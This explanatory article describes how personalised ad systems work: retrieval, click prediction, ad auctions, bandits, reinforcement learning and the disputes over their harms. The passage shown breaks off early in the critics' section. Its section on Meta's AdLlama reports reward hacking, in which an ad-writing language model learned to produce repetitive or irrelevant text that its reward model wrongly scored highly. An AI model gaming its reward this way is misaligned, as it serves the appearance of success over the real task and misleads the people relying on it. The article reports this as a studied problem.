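# Personalised ad recommendation systems: how they choose ads for individuals, and the harms in dispute

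## How an ad is chosen for one person

A personalised ad recommendation system is software that chooses which ad to show a person each time they open a page or an app. It estimates how the person would respond to each available ad, combines that estimate with what each advertiser will pay, shows the winning ad and records the result. Search engines, social networks, online shops and streaming services all use these systems. Meta (2026), which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, reported that 3.64 billion people a day used its apps in September 2026, and that it took in $64.6 billion that quarter, nearly all from advertising. It showed 10% more ads than a year earlier, at an average price 14% higher.

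*AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report by the UK data protection regulator (ICO), traces online advertising from direct deals between advertisers and publishers to "programmatic" advertising, in which software buys and sells ad space automatically. The report also describes a phase now starting, in which language models and AI agents help to plan and run campaigns. Meta, Google and Amazon each hold their users' logged-in identities, the ad space and the tools for making ads, so each can run every step itself; the trade calls them walled gardens. In the open programmatic market, separate firms store the data about people, bid for the space and assemble the ad (Rijo, *Explaining hyper-personalization*, 2026). The steps are much the same in walled gardens and the open market. Meta's engineers have described their company's steps in a series of posts since 2024, and Google documents its auction for advertisers.

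### What the platform knows and what the advertiser asks for

An impression is one showing of one ad to one person. When a woman opens Instagram on her phone, for example, one impression fills the first ad space in her feed. Meta has done much of the work of choosing that ad before she opens the app. Its ad system centres on the Generative Ads Recommendation Model (GEM), which it trains on how people interact with both ads and ordinary posts (Meta, 2025). The inputs include the person's age and location, the format and content of each ad, and a history of clicks, views and other interactions that can run to thousands of events.

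Profiling is the automated use of personal data to infer someone's traits, interests or likely behaviour. Advertisers can still choose from lists of interests such as "likes hiking", but much of the profile that matters in current systems has no such entries. According to Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026), one model processes a user's long history in advance and condenses it into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that people who behave alike get similar lists. Meta stores the embedding and retrieves it when choosing an ad for that person. The model uses no information about ads to compute the embedding, so Meta can reuse it for whichever ads it considers later.

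An embedding may therefore encode a fact about the woman that nobody recorded, such as that she is pregnant, if people with similar histories tended to be pregnant. The ICO raises a related concern that newer systems may combine conversations, behaviour and other signals to infer things a person never disclosed and would not expect anyone to work out.

The advertiser sets up a campaign with a budget, one or more versions of the ad, an audience and a goal. Choosing the audience, which might be women aged 25 to 40 in one city or everyone over 18 in a country, is called targeting. The goal is the result the advertiser wants the platform to pursue. It is often more than a click, such as a conversion, which is an action like a purchase, a sign-up or a first deposit at a betting site. Two campaigns with the same audience and picture can reach quite different people if one's goal is clicks and the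 other's is purchases, because the people who click and the people who buy only partly overlap.

### From tens of millions of ads to a few thousand

When the woman's phone requests an ad, the platform has milliseconds to choose from an enormous number of ads. No platform can run its most accurate model on all of them in that time, so it begins with retrieval, a faster and rougher search that eliminates most of them. When Meta introduced its retrieval system, Andromeda, it said that retrieval narrows tens of millions of ads to a few thousand (Meta, 2024).

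Andromeda sorts ads into a tree-like hierarchical index. A neural network scores the large branches first and continues only down the promising ones, so computation grows more slowly than the number of ads. Meta trains the index and the network together. In the more usual design, one network turns the person into a list of numbers, another does the same for each ad, and the system looks for ads whose numbers are close to the person's. Meta's earlier retrieval system relied on hand-written rules and disconnected stages, and the company concedes that this system could personalise only to a limited degree.

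Retrieval gets less attention than the auction, though it removes far more ads. If retrieval removes an ad, the advertiser cannot win the impression at any price.

### Predicting the response

Ranking models then score the few thousand remaining ads, mainly by estimating probabilities. Click-through rate, or CTR, is clicks divided by impressions, so an ad that draws 10 clicks in 1,000 impressions has a CTR of 1%. A predicted CTR is the estimated chance that this woman would click this ad now. The models also estimate the chance of a conversion.

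To produce these numbers, Meta's live ranking model combines the stored embedding with the person's most recent actions and the details of the candidate ad. A mechanism called attention, which language models also use, weighs each of the person's past actions by its relevance to the ad. If the ad is for running shoes, last week's visit to a race organiser's page would presumably count for more than a year of watching cooking videos.

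Meta uses GEM to help train these live models, the hundreds of smaller models that serve users directly. It does this partly through distillation, in which engineers train a small model to reproduce a large one's outputs. GEM's outputs can become outdated over time, so Meta adds a component that corrects them against the latest observed results. With this setup, a person's response to video ads on Instagram can also improve predictions for her Facebook feed.

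Meta's *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the model had trillions of "sparse" parameters, which are the entries in very large lookup tables, and billions of "dense" ones, which do the calculation. The computation used to train it had quadrupled in twelve months. Earlier that year, Meta (2026) had announced an Adaptive Ranking Model, which lets it use models of similar size and complexity in the live stage, where only small ones used to be fast enough.

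GEM borrows the architecture and size of large language models (LLMs), but it predicts clicks and conversions, so the term "LLM scale" can mislead. According to a statement quoted in Briefly's *'Not a big part of the work'*, language models themselves were not yet a large part of Meta's core ranking. Meta has since begun to use them in limited ways. Its third-quarter report for 2026, as covered in TheWrap's *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip*, included an early Instagram trial that used language models to interpret users' preferences.

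Meta gives a performance figure for nearly all of these changes, and the figures in the table are all its own claims. Those for the third quarter of 2025 come from PPC Land's *Meta reports 26% revenue growth amid infrastructure spending surge*, those for the third quarter of 2026 from TheWrap, and the rest from Meta's engineering posts.

| What changed | When reported | Gain claimed by Meta |
|---|---|---|
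| Andromeda retrieval | December 2024 | Recall up 6%; "ads quality" up 8% on selected segments |
| GEM | Second quarter of 2025 | Conversions up 5% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook Feed |
| Andromeda, later version | Third quarter of 2025 | "Ads quality" up 14% on Facebook |
| Larger live ranking model, in testing | Third quarter of 2025 | Conversions up more than 2% on Instagram |
| Sequence model with other model changes | August 2026 | Conversions up 6% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook; Facebook ad clicks up 3.5% |
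| Ad models and "user understanding" | Third quarter of 2026 | Facebook ad clicks up 8.3%; conversions up 15.7% |
| Language-model trial | Third quarter of 2026 | App-event conversions up 1% on Instagram |

Recall here is the share of worthwhile ads that survive the first cut. The post that introduced Andromeda does not define "ads quality". The engineering posts on Andromeda, GEM and the sequence model also omit how Meta ran the comparisons and how uncertain the results are. The gains overlap, so they should not be added together. Still, the direction is believable, because Meta has a strong commercial reason to measure these effects properly, and a few per cent on a base of its size is a great deal of money. A rise in conversions does not show how many of those purchases would have happened anyway. That requires measuring lift, the change in behaviour that an ad causes, by comparing people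 who got the ad with similar people who did not.

### The auction

The platform now has a few thousand ads, each with a bid and a predicted click-through rate (CTR). It can't compare the bids directly, because a high bid per click earns it nothing if nobody clicks. Instead, it multiplies each bid by the predicted CTR to get the expected value of one impression, which the industry usually quotes per 1,000 impressions.

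Suppose that two ads are left. The advertiser behind ad A bids $2.00 a click, and the advertiser behind ad B bids $0.50.

| Person | Ad | Bid per click | Predicted CTR | Value per 1,000 impressions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | $2.00 | 1% | $20 | Loses |
| First | B | $0.50 | 6% | $30 | Wins |
| Second | A | $2.00 | 1% | $20 | Wins |
| Second | B | $0.50 | 2% | $10 | Loses |

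For the first person, B wins with a quarter of A's bid because she is predicted to be six times as likely to click B's ad as A's. For the second person, the bids are the same, but A wins because the predicted chances of a click are different.

Under a second-price rule, the winner pays the lowest amount that would still have won. For the first person, B has to match A's $20 per thousand impressions. At a 6% click rate, B expects 60 clicks from those impressions, so it pays $20 divided by 60, or about $0.33 a click. For the second person, A has to match only $10 and expects 10 clicks, so it pays $1.00 a click. The rule is attractive because, at least when a single space is for sale, an advertiser gains nothing by bidding less than a click is worth to it, since its bid affects whether it wins but the price depends on the competition.

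Beginners' guides often simplify the rule. OpenClassrooms' *Understand How Google Ads Auctions Work*, for example, says the winner pays one cent more than its closest competitor. That is true only if the two ads have the same predicted response and quality. In the example above, B pays a sixth of its rival's bid.

Because the system multiplies the predicted chance of a click by the advertiser's bid, the prediction must be numerically accurate as well as rank the ads in the right order. If the first person's true chance of clicking B were 3% and the model still predicted 6%, B would win and bring in about $10 per thousand impressions. With a correct estimate, B would be valued at $15 per thousand impressions and A would win instead, paying $1.50 a click and bringing in $15 per thousand impressions. The error loses the platform a third of that revenue, and the person sees an ad that interests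 her less than the model predicted.

The calculation for campaigns that aim at conversions has one more step. If an advertiser will pay $40 for a sale, the predicted CTR is 1%, and 5% of those who click are predicted to buy, that makes one sale per 2,000 impressions. The ad is then worth $20 per thousand impressions, the same as ad A. Meta's *Bidding overview* uses "effective bid" for the figure that combines an advertiser's bid and bidding strategy with the probability of the result the advertiser wants.

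Platforms then adjust for quality. Graphed's *What is Facebook Ad Bidding?*, written for advertisers, gives Meta's rule as total value equals the bid times the estimated action rate, plus ad quality. Marin Software's *How to Structure for Scale on Facebook* lists feedback from people who view or hide the ad among several sources for the quality term. In the first person's case, if the platform credits ad A with $12 per thousand for quality and B with nothing, A now totals $32 against B's $30 and takes the space. The platform gives up some immediate income, presumably because it expects people who see fewer irritating ads to keep coming back.

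Google's version is less transparent. Its help page on the auction lists six factors: the bid, the quality of the ad and of the page it leads to, the expected effect of extras such as a phone number, minimum thresholds, the context of the search and the competitiveness of the auction. Context covers the search terms, location, device and time as well as "other user signals and attributes". Older guides reduce these factors to the bid multiplied by Quality Score, the rating from 1 to 10 that advertisers see in their accounts, but Google publishes no formula, as the search-marketing vendor Seonio points out. Quality affects the price as well as the ranking, and according to Google's *About Ad Rank*, better ads often cost advertisers less per click. According to Google's *Ad Rank thresholds*, the company sets the thresholds afresh at each auction, higher for poor ads and for prominent positions,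 and they can vary with the user's location and device.

Google also departs from the pure second-price rule. An advertiser whose ad ranks far above the next may pay more per click in return for greater certainty of winning. The $0.33 in the example therefore illustrates the mechanism but is unlikely to match what Google would charge.

In machine learning terms, a system's policy is the rule it uses to pick an ad, based on its data about the person. Its reward is the number that engineers train it to increase, such as clicks or revenue. The policy in the example is to show the ad with the highest expected value. Real systems also sometimes show an ad whose effect is uncertain instead of the one predicted to do best, which is called exploration.

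### Why delivery does most of the choosing

An advertiser specifies the audience it wants (targeting), and the platform chooses who within that audience sees the ad (delivery). Jon Loomer Digital, a firm that teaches businesses to advertise on Facebook, warns that nobody in a chosen audience is certain to see the ad, because it must first win an auction for each person.

The audience an advertiser selects can be much larger than the group that sees the ad. At $20 per thousand impressions, an advertiser with $4,000 that accepts any adult in a region with 10 million adults can buy 200,000 impressions, enough to reach 2% of them once. The platform chooses who sees the ad by predicting who is most likely to do what the campaign asks for. An advertiser can therefore set a neutral audience and still reach a narrow group that it never named and may not be able to identify.

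Advertisers once chose their audiences themselves, by age, interests and past behaviour. Platforms now encourage them to leave that choice to automated systems. Meta's Advantage+ suite automates the audience, budget and bids, and Jon Loomer Digital's *Meta Andromeda* quotes an April 2025 Meta post describing a shift in attention from niche targeting to "creative diversification", which means supplying many different versions of an ad. Ten versions of a gym ad will appeal to ten somewhat different kinds of people, and the delivery system finds out which. Advertisers therefore still influence who sees a campaign, but increasingly through what the ads look like.

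Platforms have also automated much of the bidding. Meta now sets most bids itself, as Jon Loomer Digital (2025) explains, though an advertiser can still impose a limit or a target cost. With Google's automated bidding, according to the guide *Google ad rank*, a business states what it will pay for a conversion, or what return it wants on its spending, and Google works out the bid for each auction. In Google's Performance Max campaigns, the most automated of these, the business supplies a goal, a budget, text, images and video, and Google distributes the ads across Search, YouTube, Gmail and its other properties. Google uses any audience the business suggests as a hint, and can also show the ads to other people. TikTok's Smart+ campaigns automate the audience, the bidding and the selection of videos.

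As evidence for automation, Meta reports that advertisers who newly switched on its AI-driven targeting features saw a 22% higher return on ad spend, the revenue an advertiser credits to its ads for each dollar it spends on them. These advertisers chose to switch, and Meta's post does not mention a comparison group, so some of the difference may come from who they were or what else they changed. Another argument for broad targeting is that a platform sees the behaviour of billions of people across millions of campaigns, while a shop owner guessing that her customers are "women interested in yoga" has far less information.

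### Display and the record

The winning ad appears in the woman's feed. The advertiser has usually made it beforehand, but some systems also adapt the ad to the viewer. Rijo gives the example of Amazon's Dynamic TV Creative, announced in May 2026 for ads on Prime Video. The advertiser uploads one basic ad. Amazon then uses each viewer's shopping, browsing and streaming to estimate how close she is to buying, and changes the product picture, headline, details and button. The button may offer to put the item in her basket or send it to her phone. Amazon claims, from internal data of August 2025, that adaptive ads across its ad-buying platform returned 7.2% more per dollar spent, but it had published no results for the television version. Adaptive display ads date back to at least 2009, when Google bought Teracent, a company that made them. The older systems filled slots in a designer's template,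 whereas generative AI can write the words and alter the image each time the ad is shown.

Finally, the platform logs the ad, the person, the time and place, the prediction and the price. Any click comes within seconds. A conversion may take days and usually happens on the advertiser's own site, so the advertiser has to report it to the platform, typically through a small piece of code on the page or a direct link between the two companies' servers. Clicks and conversions are rare compared with impressions, so most log entries show neither.

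Those entries become training data for the next round of predictions. They cover only ads that were shown. The log records how the first person responded to ad B, but not how she would have responded to ad A, which she never saw because it lost the auction.

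## How the system learns from clicks and purchases

An ad system can learn from its log in three main ways. Supervised prediction uses past impressions to estimate the next response. A contextual bandit also chooses some ads to find out how people respond to them. Reinforcement learning plans over a person's whole series of visits. Companies often combine these methods.

### Predicting clicks from past impressions

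In supervised learning, engineers train a model on past cases whose outcomes they already know. Each impression is one case, and the outcome is whether the person clicked. Mladenov, Boutilier and colleagues (2017), in *Logistic Markov Decision Processes*, called logistic regression the workhorse for this task. The model turns the person, the ad, the page and the person's history into a long list of yes-or-no features and gives each feature a weight. It adds up the weights of the features that apply, which produces a score s, and converts the score into a probability:

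predicted CTR = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Suppose an ad for running shoes has a starting score of −4, which gives a predicted CTR of 1.8%. If the person visited a race organiser's page last week and that feature has a weight of +1, the score rises to −3 and the predicted CTR to 4.7%.

The system learns its weights from the log. For each impression, training compares the prediction with the outcome and adjusts the weights in proportion to the error. If the predicted CTR was 4.7%, a click pushes the weights up in proportion to 0.953, and no click pushes them down in proportion to 0.047. If people click 4.7% of the time, the rare large increases and frequent small decreases cancel out, and the weights settle. This way, the model can reach the numerically accurate probabilities that the auction needs. Meta's newer ranking models use large neural networks instead of the weighted sum, but they also learn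 from recorded responses.

### Why the log has gaps

The log holds responses only to the ads that the system showed. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2014) compares this gap to not knowing how a patient would have done on another treatment.

Missing data about an ad matters most when the system always shows the ad with the best record so far, which engineers call a greedy policy. Suppose an established ad has 50 clicks in 1,000 impressions, a click-through rate of 5%. A new ad would get 8% if the system showed it widely, but the system has shown it only ten times. There is a 43% chance that nobody clicked in those ten impressions. If nobody did, the system estimates the new ad's rate at zero, stops showing it and never collects the data that would correct the estimate. Over the next million impressions, the system gets about 30,000 fewer clicks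 than it would have by showing the new ad, but in its log the established ad still looks like the best choice.

If a system rarely shows gym ads to retired people, it has few examples to learn which of them would join a gym. *BanditLP* (Nguyen, Zelditch and colleagues, 2026) describes a "rich get richer" pattern in which models keep recommending items similar to those that are already popular. Collecting more data with the same way of choosing ads does little to help, because the data mostly covers the same ads and people.

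The gaps also make it hard to judge a new policy from old records. If the new policy would show someone a different ad from the one she saw, the log doesn't contain her response to it. Off-policy evaluation methods estimate the new policy's performance despite this. One approach predicts the missing responses, and another gives extra weight to recorded choices that the new policy would make more often than the old one did. The weighting works only if the old policy had some chance of making those choices, so a system that sometimes experiments leaves a more useful log.

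### Contextual bandits

A contextual bandit is a learning algorithm that uses information about a visitor to pick one option per visit, and gets feedback only on that option. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. A gambler facing several machines learns about each one only by playing it. In an ad system, each available ad corresponds to a machine, and the context is the information about the person, the ads and the page.

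At each visit the bandit observes the context, chooses an ad, records the reward and updates its estimates. Researchers measure its performance by regret, which is the expected total reward from always making the best choice minus the expected total reward from the choices the bandit made. The bandit can exploit, by showing the ad that looks best so far, or explore, by trying other ads to improve its estimates. Exploring usually loses some clicks now but can gain more later.

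The simplest bandit rule is epsilon-greedy. The system shows a random ad on a small fraction of visits, called epsilon, and otherwise shows the ad with the best record. With epsilon at 10% and the two ads above, the new ad gets half of the random visits, or 5% of the total. Over 10,000 visits, it gets about 500 impressions, easily enough to show that its CTR is well above zero. However, the system ignores past results when it picks a random ad, so it keeps showing ads already known to be poor.

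An upper-confidence rule favours exploring ads whose CTR is uncertain. It adds a margin to each ad's estimated CTR and shows the ad with the highest total. In a simple version, the margin is a constant divided by the square root of the ad's number of impressions. If the constant is 1, the established ad scores 5% plus 3.2%, or 8.2%. The new ad, with no clicks in ten impressions, scores zero plus 31.6%, so it is shown on the next visit. Its margin shrinks with each impression, so the system keeps choosing it only if people click on it.

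Neither calculation uses any information about the person. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, added that information in an algorithm called LinUCB. For each article, LinUCB estimates a click rate as a weighted sum of the visitor's features. It then adds a margin that depends on how much it has learned from similar visitors:

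score = xᵀθ + α√(xᵀA⁻¹x)

Here x is the list of features, θ holds the estimated weights, A summarises the visitors who have already seen the article, and α sets how much the system explores. If LinUCB has shown an article to thousands of young men and hardly any older women, the margin is small for the next young man and large for the next older woman. A second version of the algorithm shares some weights among all articles, so what it learns about one helps with others.

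Li and colleagues tested their algorithm on more than 33 million events from Yahoo's front page, where Yahoo had picked articles at random for some visitors. They kept only the events in which the algorithm would have chosen the article Yahoo had shown. Because Yahoo's choices were random, those events gave a fair estimate of how the algorithm would have performed. It got 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit that ignored the visitor's features, and its advantage was larger when data was scarce. The test covered news articles, which have no bids or budgets, so the size of the gain may not carry over to ads.

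### One choice by Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling uses random draws to explore. For each ad, the system keeps a probability distribution over the click-through rates the ad might have. At each visit, it draws one possible rate from each ad's distribution and shows the ad with the highest draw. The draws barely vary for an ad with a long record but vary widely for an ad with a short one, so the system sometimes shows a little-tested ad because it happened to get a very high draw.

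The beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), is the usual choice for modelling click rates. Its average is a / (a + b). *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) starts each option at Beta(1, 1), which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Each click adds 1 to a, and each impression without a click adds 1 to b.

The established ad again has 50 clicks in 1,000 impressions. Its distribution is Beta(51, 951), which has an average of 5.1%, with 95% of its probability between 3.8% and 6.5%. This time the new ad has 1 click in 10 impressions. Its distribution is Beta(2, 10), which has an average of 16.7% and a 95% range from 2.3% to 41.3%.

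Suppose the system draws 5.4% for the established ad and 12% for the new one. It shows the new ad, whose distribution becomes Beta(3, 10) if the person clicks and Beta(2, 11) if they don't. On another visit the draws might be 4.9% and 3.1%, and the system would show the established ad. The new ad has the higher draw about 89% of the time. The next table shows how that percentage changes if the new ad's true CTR is nearer 4% and the established ad's record stays the same.

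| New ad's record | Distribution | Average | Chance that the system shows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 click in 10 | Beta(2, 10) | 16.7% | 89% |
| 4 clicks in 100 | Beta(5, 97) | 4.9% | 42% |
| 40 clicks in 1,000 | Beta(41, 961) | 4.1% | 14% |

The system therefore gradually shows the new ad less often as evidence against it builds up. It also almost never picks options already known to be bad. In an example from *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017), Thompson sampling picks three options about 82%, 0% and 18% of the time, while a rule that explores at random would keep trying all three.

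The 89% depends heavily on the starting assumption. Beta(1, 1) has an average of 50%, and few ads have a CTR anywhere near that. If both ads started from Beta(1, 19), which has an average of 5%, the new ad would win about 57% of the time. A real system can base the starting point on the records of other ads, and *Fast Approximate Bayesian Contextual Cold Start Learning (FAB-COST)* (2020) recommends sharing information among similar ads when there are many of them. The system also doesn't have to update after every impression. In *Online Evaluation of Audiences for Targeted Advertising via Bandit Experiments* (2019), Thompson sampling chooses among versions of an ad for a whole batch of users before it updates the distributions.

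Thompson sampling is an old idea that was slow to catch on. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling* (2011), Chapelle and Li found it highly competitive on simulated and real data, and were surprised it wasn't more popular given how easy it is to implement.

### Exploration in LinkedIn's marketing emails

Nguyen and colleagues put a modern version into use at LinkedIn, where it selects which marketing emails to send to which members each week. Apart from the lack of an auction, this is close to choosing ads, because the system predicts each member's response to each campaign and learns only from the emails it sends.

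One neural network predicts whether an email will lead to a conversion, and another predicts whether it will make the member unsubscribe from marketing emails. In a method called neural Thompson sampling, the system uses the last few layers of each network to estimate how uncertain its prediction is, then draws a random value from around that prediction. A separate model estimates the lifetime value of a conversion, and the system multiplies that value by the randomly drawn conversion probability.

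The system then uses a linear program, a standard method for dividing something up under fixed limits, to choose the probability of sending each campaign to each member. The limits cap total unsubscriptions and the number of emails a member can receive, and set a minimum number of emails for consumer products and for business products. The calculation can involve tens of billions of variables because it considers every pairing of a member and a campaign.

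For the test, the team randomly assigned users to this system or to one with the same models and limits but no Thompson sampling. Once the test began, each system trained only on data from its own users. If they had shared data, the system without Thompson sampling would have learned from the other's exploration without exploring itself, and the test would have understated the benefit. The test ran for seven weeks, and both systems updated weekly.

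| Measure | Change with exploration | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | +3.08% | +0.17% to +5.99% |
| Conversion rate | −0.01% | −0.26% to +0.23% |
| Unsubscription rate | −1.51% | −2.25% to −0.72% |

The evidence is stronger for the fall in unsubscriptions than for the rise in revenue. The interval for revenue starts just above zero, so the true gain could be very small. Nguyen and colleagues interpret flat conversions and higher revenue as a sign that exploration has long-term benefits, but seven weeks is a short time in which to see them. The higher revenue may also have come from more valuable conversions rather than more of them, since the system weighted each conversion by its lifetime value.

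The team's simulations show more directly how exploration helps a system overcome biased data. In one, the earlier policy had recommended only the top 30% of products. A system that did not explore stopped improving early, while the full system, which explored within set limits, kept finding better choices. A third system, which explored without having to respect those limits, earned the most but repeatedly broke them. The team estimated many of the users' responses from those of similar users, so the simulation is better evidence that exploration helps than of how much it helps.

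### Planning over a person's visits

A bandit treats each visit as if it came from a new person. Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations*, argue that this suits websites less as more of their visitors return. An ad can also affect how someone responds to later ads. Mladenov and colleagues write that seeing an ad may make a person more likely to click on related ads, because she now knows about the product, or less likely, because she has learned to ignore them.

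Reinforcement learning takes these effects into account. At each visit, the system observes the person's state, meaning the information it has about her. It chooses an ad and receives a reward, and her state changes before the next visit. The system estimates the value of showing ad a to a person in state s as:

Q(s, a) = immediate reward + γ × expected value of the next state

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a future reward counts. At zero, the system optimises only for the current visit, as a bandit does.

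In advertising, the total reward expected from one person over all her visits is her lifetime value, or LTV. Theocharous and colleagues measure it in clicks per visitor, whereas CTR, with one ad per visit, is clicks per visit. The two can favour different policies. Suppose that a furniture shop has 1,000 visitors, none of whom comes more than twice:

- Under the discount policy, the shop advertises a sofa discount at every visit. On each visit, 5% click, and 20% of the visitors return once.
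- Under the guide policy, the shop first advertises a guide to choosing a sofa, which 2% click. Then 70% of the visitors return and see the discount, which 8% of them click.

| Policy | Visits | Clicks | CTR | Clicks per visitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount | 1,200 | 60 | 5.0% | 0.060 |
| Guide | 1,700 | 76 | 4.5% | 0.076 |

A shop that judged the two policies by click-through rate would choose the discount policy and lose more than a fifth of the clicks it could have had. The guide policy's advantage under reinforcement learning depends on the discount factor γ, which sets how much later clicks count, because most of its clicks come on the second visit. If γ is below about 0.65, the discount policy scores higher.

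Businesses are drawn to lifetime value (LTV) because much of their income comes from returning customers. A streaming service can afford to lose money on a subscriber's first month if she stays for two years. A member who unsubscribes from LinkedIn's marketing emails can't respond to future email campaigns, so an email that makes one sale but leads several members to unsubscribe may cost more than it earns.

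Theocharous and colleagues estimate the value of later visits with a method called fitted Q iteration, which starts with a model that predicts immediate clicks. For each recorded visit, the method adds the observed reward to the discounted value that the model predicts for the person's next visit, then retrains the model on these totals. As this is repeated, the model's estimate for each ad comes to include the later clicks that the ad helped to produce. Mladenov and colleagues instead extend an existing click predictor so that it also predicts how the person's features will change after each ad.

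Both approaches need records of whole series of visits, and mistakes can build up along the way. In 2017 Mladenov and colleagues wrote that such methods were not yet used in practical ad systems. In 2020 Theocharous and colleagues, whose own work includes guarantees of performance before deployment, still described the methods as in their infancy. LinkedIn's 2026 system is simpler. It multiplies each predicted conversion by an estimate of lifetime value but does not plan a sequence of emails. A system that does full planning can also earn more by changing how a person will respond later.

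### Clicks, conversions and lift

All of these methods increase whatever reward the engineers choose. Clicks are the easiest to learn from because they are common and arrive within seconds. If 1% of impressions lead to a click and 5% of those who click go on to buy, 100,000 impressions produce about 1,000 clicks but only 50 purchases. Random variation is about 3% for the number of clicks and about 14% for purchases. Purchases are closer to what the advertiser wants, but the system needs far more data to tell two ads apart by purchases than by clicks.

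Lift, the increase in the chance of a purchase that an ad causes, would measure what the advertiser's money had achieved. Suppose one woman has a pair of shoes in her online basket. She has a 20% chance of buying them without an ad and a 21% chance with one. Another woman has never heard of the brand, and the ad raises her chance from 1% to 4%. A system trained on conversions would show the ad to the first woman, because 21% is higher than 4%. A system trained on lift would show it to the second, because the ad raises her chance of buying by three percentage points and the first woman's by only one.

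Lift is also the hardest of the three to measure, because the platform has to withhold the ad from a random group for comparison. Suppose 50 of 100,000 people who get the ad buy the product, as do 40 of 100,000 who don't get it. The ad appears to have raised sales by a quarter, but the difference of 10 purchases has a standard error of about 9.5, so chance could easily explain it. Estimating lift for each kind of person requires many such comparisons, each with less data.

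All three rewards leave out things that matter to the person who sees the ad.

| Training target | What the system counts | What it leaves out about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | She opened the ad | Whether she clicked by accident or because the ad misled her, and whether she found anything useful |
| Conversions | She bought, signed up or deposited money | Whether she would have done so anyway, could afford it or later regretted it |
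| Lift | The ad changed what she did | Whether the change was good for her |

Measuring lift therefore helps the advertiser but not necessarily the user. A betting ad that persuades someone to make a deposit she can't afford has high lift. Businesses can add other signals, as LinkedIn did with its limit on unsubscriptions, but that limit accounts only for people annoyed enough to unsubscribe.

### Learning to write the ad

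The methods so far choose among existing ads. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta has also used clicks to train a language model, AdLlama, to write ads. AdLlama works inside a tool called Text Generation. An advertiser types ad text, the model suggests variations, and the advertiser can run up to five versions. The tool's first language model, released in November 2023, had learned to imitate examples of rewritten ads.

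To train AdLlama, the team collected cases in which advertisers had tested several human-written texts with the same image and audience. The team turned these into about 7 million pairs of texts, each labelled with which text had the higher click-through rate, and used them to train a reward model that scores any ad text. The difference between two texts' scores determines the predicted chance that one will get a higher click-through rate than the other. On pairs not used in training, the reward model picked the text with the higher rate about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

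The team then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to write text with higher scores, subtracting penalties for length and for straying too far from the original model. After some training, the scores kept rising while the text became repetitive or irrelevant. The language model was producing text that the reward model mistakenly scored highly, a problem known as reward hacking. The team used a second reward model and a few human ratings to choose an earlier saved version whose text was still good.

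Meta tested AdLlama for ten weeks in early 2024 on 34,849 US advertisers, randomly assigning each to AdLlama or to an improved imitation model. CTR was 6.7% higher with AdLlama, at about 3.3% compared with 3.1%. The p-value was 0.03, and the reported standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from less than 1% to about 13%, so there is reasonable evidence of some improvement, but the size of the improvement is quite uncertain. The test compared two AI models, so it does not show how either would have done against text written entirely by people.

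Some of the extra clicks may have come from giving Meta's delivery system more variations to choose from, rather than from better writing. Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more variations, though no more ads, and the delivery system favours the variations that perform best. The delivery system also did the personalising. AdLlama's reward was each text's average CTR, so it did not write for individual readers.

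Jiang and colleagues used clicks as a stand-in for purchases, which were too rare to give a clear signal. They trained their ad-writing model, AdLlama, once on past data. They propose that future versions learn repeatedly from the results of AI-written ads and explore formats that advertisers have not used before.

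## Four views of personalised advertising

A system that learns to increase clicks or purchases may or may not benefit the people who see its ads. Defenders of personalised advertising think that it benefits them on the whole. Critics think it exploits people. Some AI safety researchers worry about what a system might learn to do to people to get their clicks. Sceptics doubt that personalisation does nearly as much as sellers and critics claim. The views overlap, and some critics borrow the sceptics' arguments.

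### Defenders and the value of a good match

The traditional defence of advertising is that it informs people. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, who are critics, set out this defence in *Online Manipulation* (2019). On this view, consumers who know about the available products can choose better among them, and supply and prices adjust to their choices. Personalisation makes the information more useful. An ad for prams is of some use to a woman expecting a baby but probably of none to her retired neighbour, so showing it only to her saves her some searching and spares him an interruption.

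Defenders also argue that targeted ads help small firms. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) is a US think tank partly funded by technology companies, according to Daily Research News. ITIF's *Banning Targeted Ads Would Sink Internet Economy* (2022) argues that businesses rely on targeted ads to reach customers more cheaply and effectively. Suppose one person in 200 might want a small firm's climbing shoes. Untargeted ads at $5 per thousand impressions reach five such people, at $1 each. If targeted ads cost $20 per thousand but one viewer in ten is interested, they reach 100, at 20 cents each. A two-person workshop can't afford the waste of untargeted ads, though a national brand may be able to.

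Apps and websites also depend on the revenue, as ITIF points out. Meta's revenue of $64.6 billion in one quarter came to about $18 for each person who used its apps daily, or $71 a year at that rate. Many of them could not or would not pay that much for a subscription. Because advertisers pay more to reach people with money to spend, richer users in effect subsidise poorer ones.

As for harm, defenders reply that sellers have always tried to persuade people, and that earlier alarms proved exaggerated. In the 1950s, reports that advertisers could influence people with subliminal messages caused a public scare, but the best-known experiments turned out to be bogus. *Digital Market Manipulation* (Calo, 2014) recounts that episode and cites John Calfee's 1997 book *Fear of Persuasion*, which favours industry self-regulation. Calo also reports a common view among economists that when a firm uses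 what it knows about a buyer to charge her more, money moves from her to the firm, but that alone doesn't make the market less efficient, and other buyers may pay less.

Few defenders claim that every targeted ad is harmless. ITIF wants a federal privacy law and more transparency in online advertising, so that regulators can deal with scammers without losing the benefits of targeting.

### Critics and the search for weak points

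Ryan Calo, a law professor, starts from an idea that Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar called "market manipulation" in 1999. People make predictable mistakes, such as seeing $9.99 as closer to $9 than to $10, and firms profit from them. A firm that refuses to exploit such mistakes may lose business to competitors that do.

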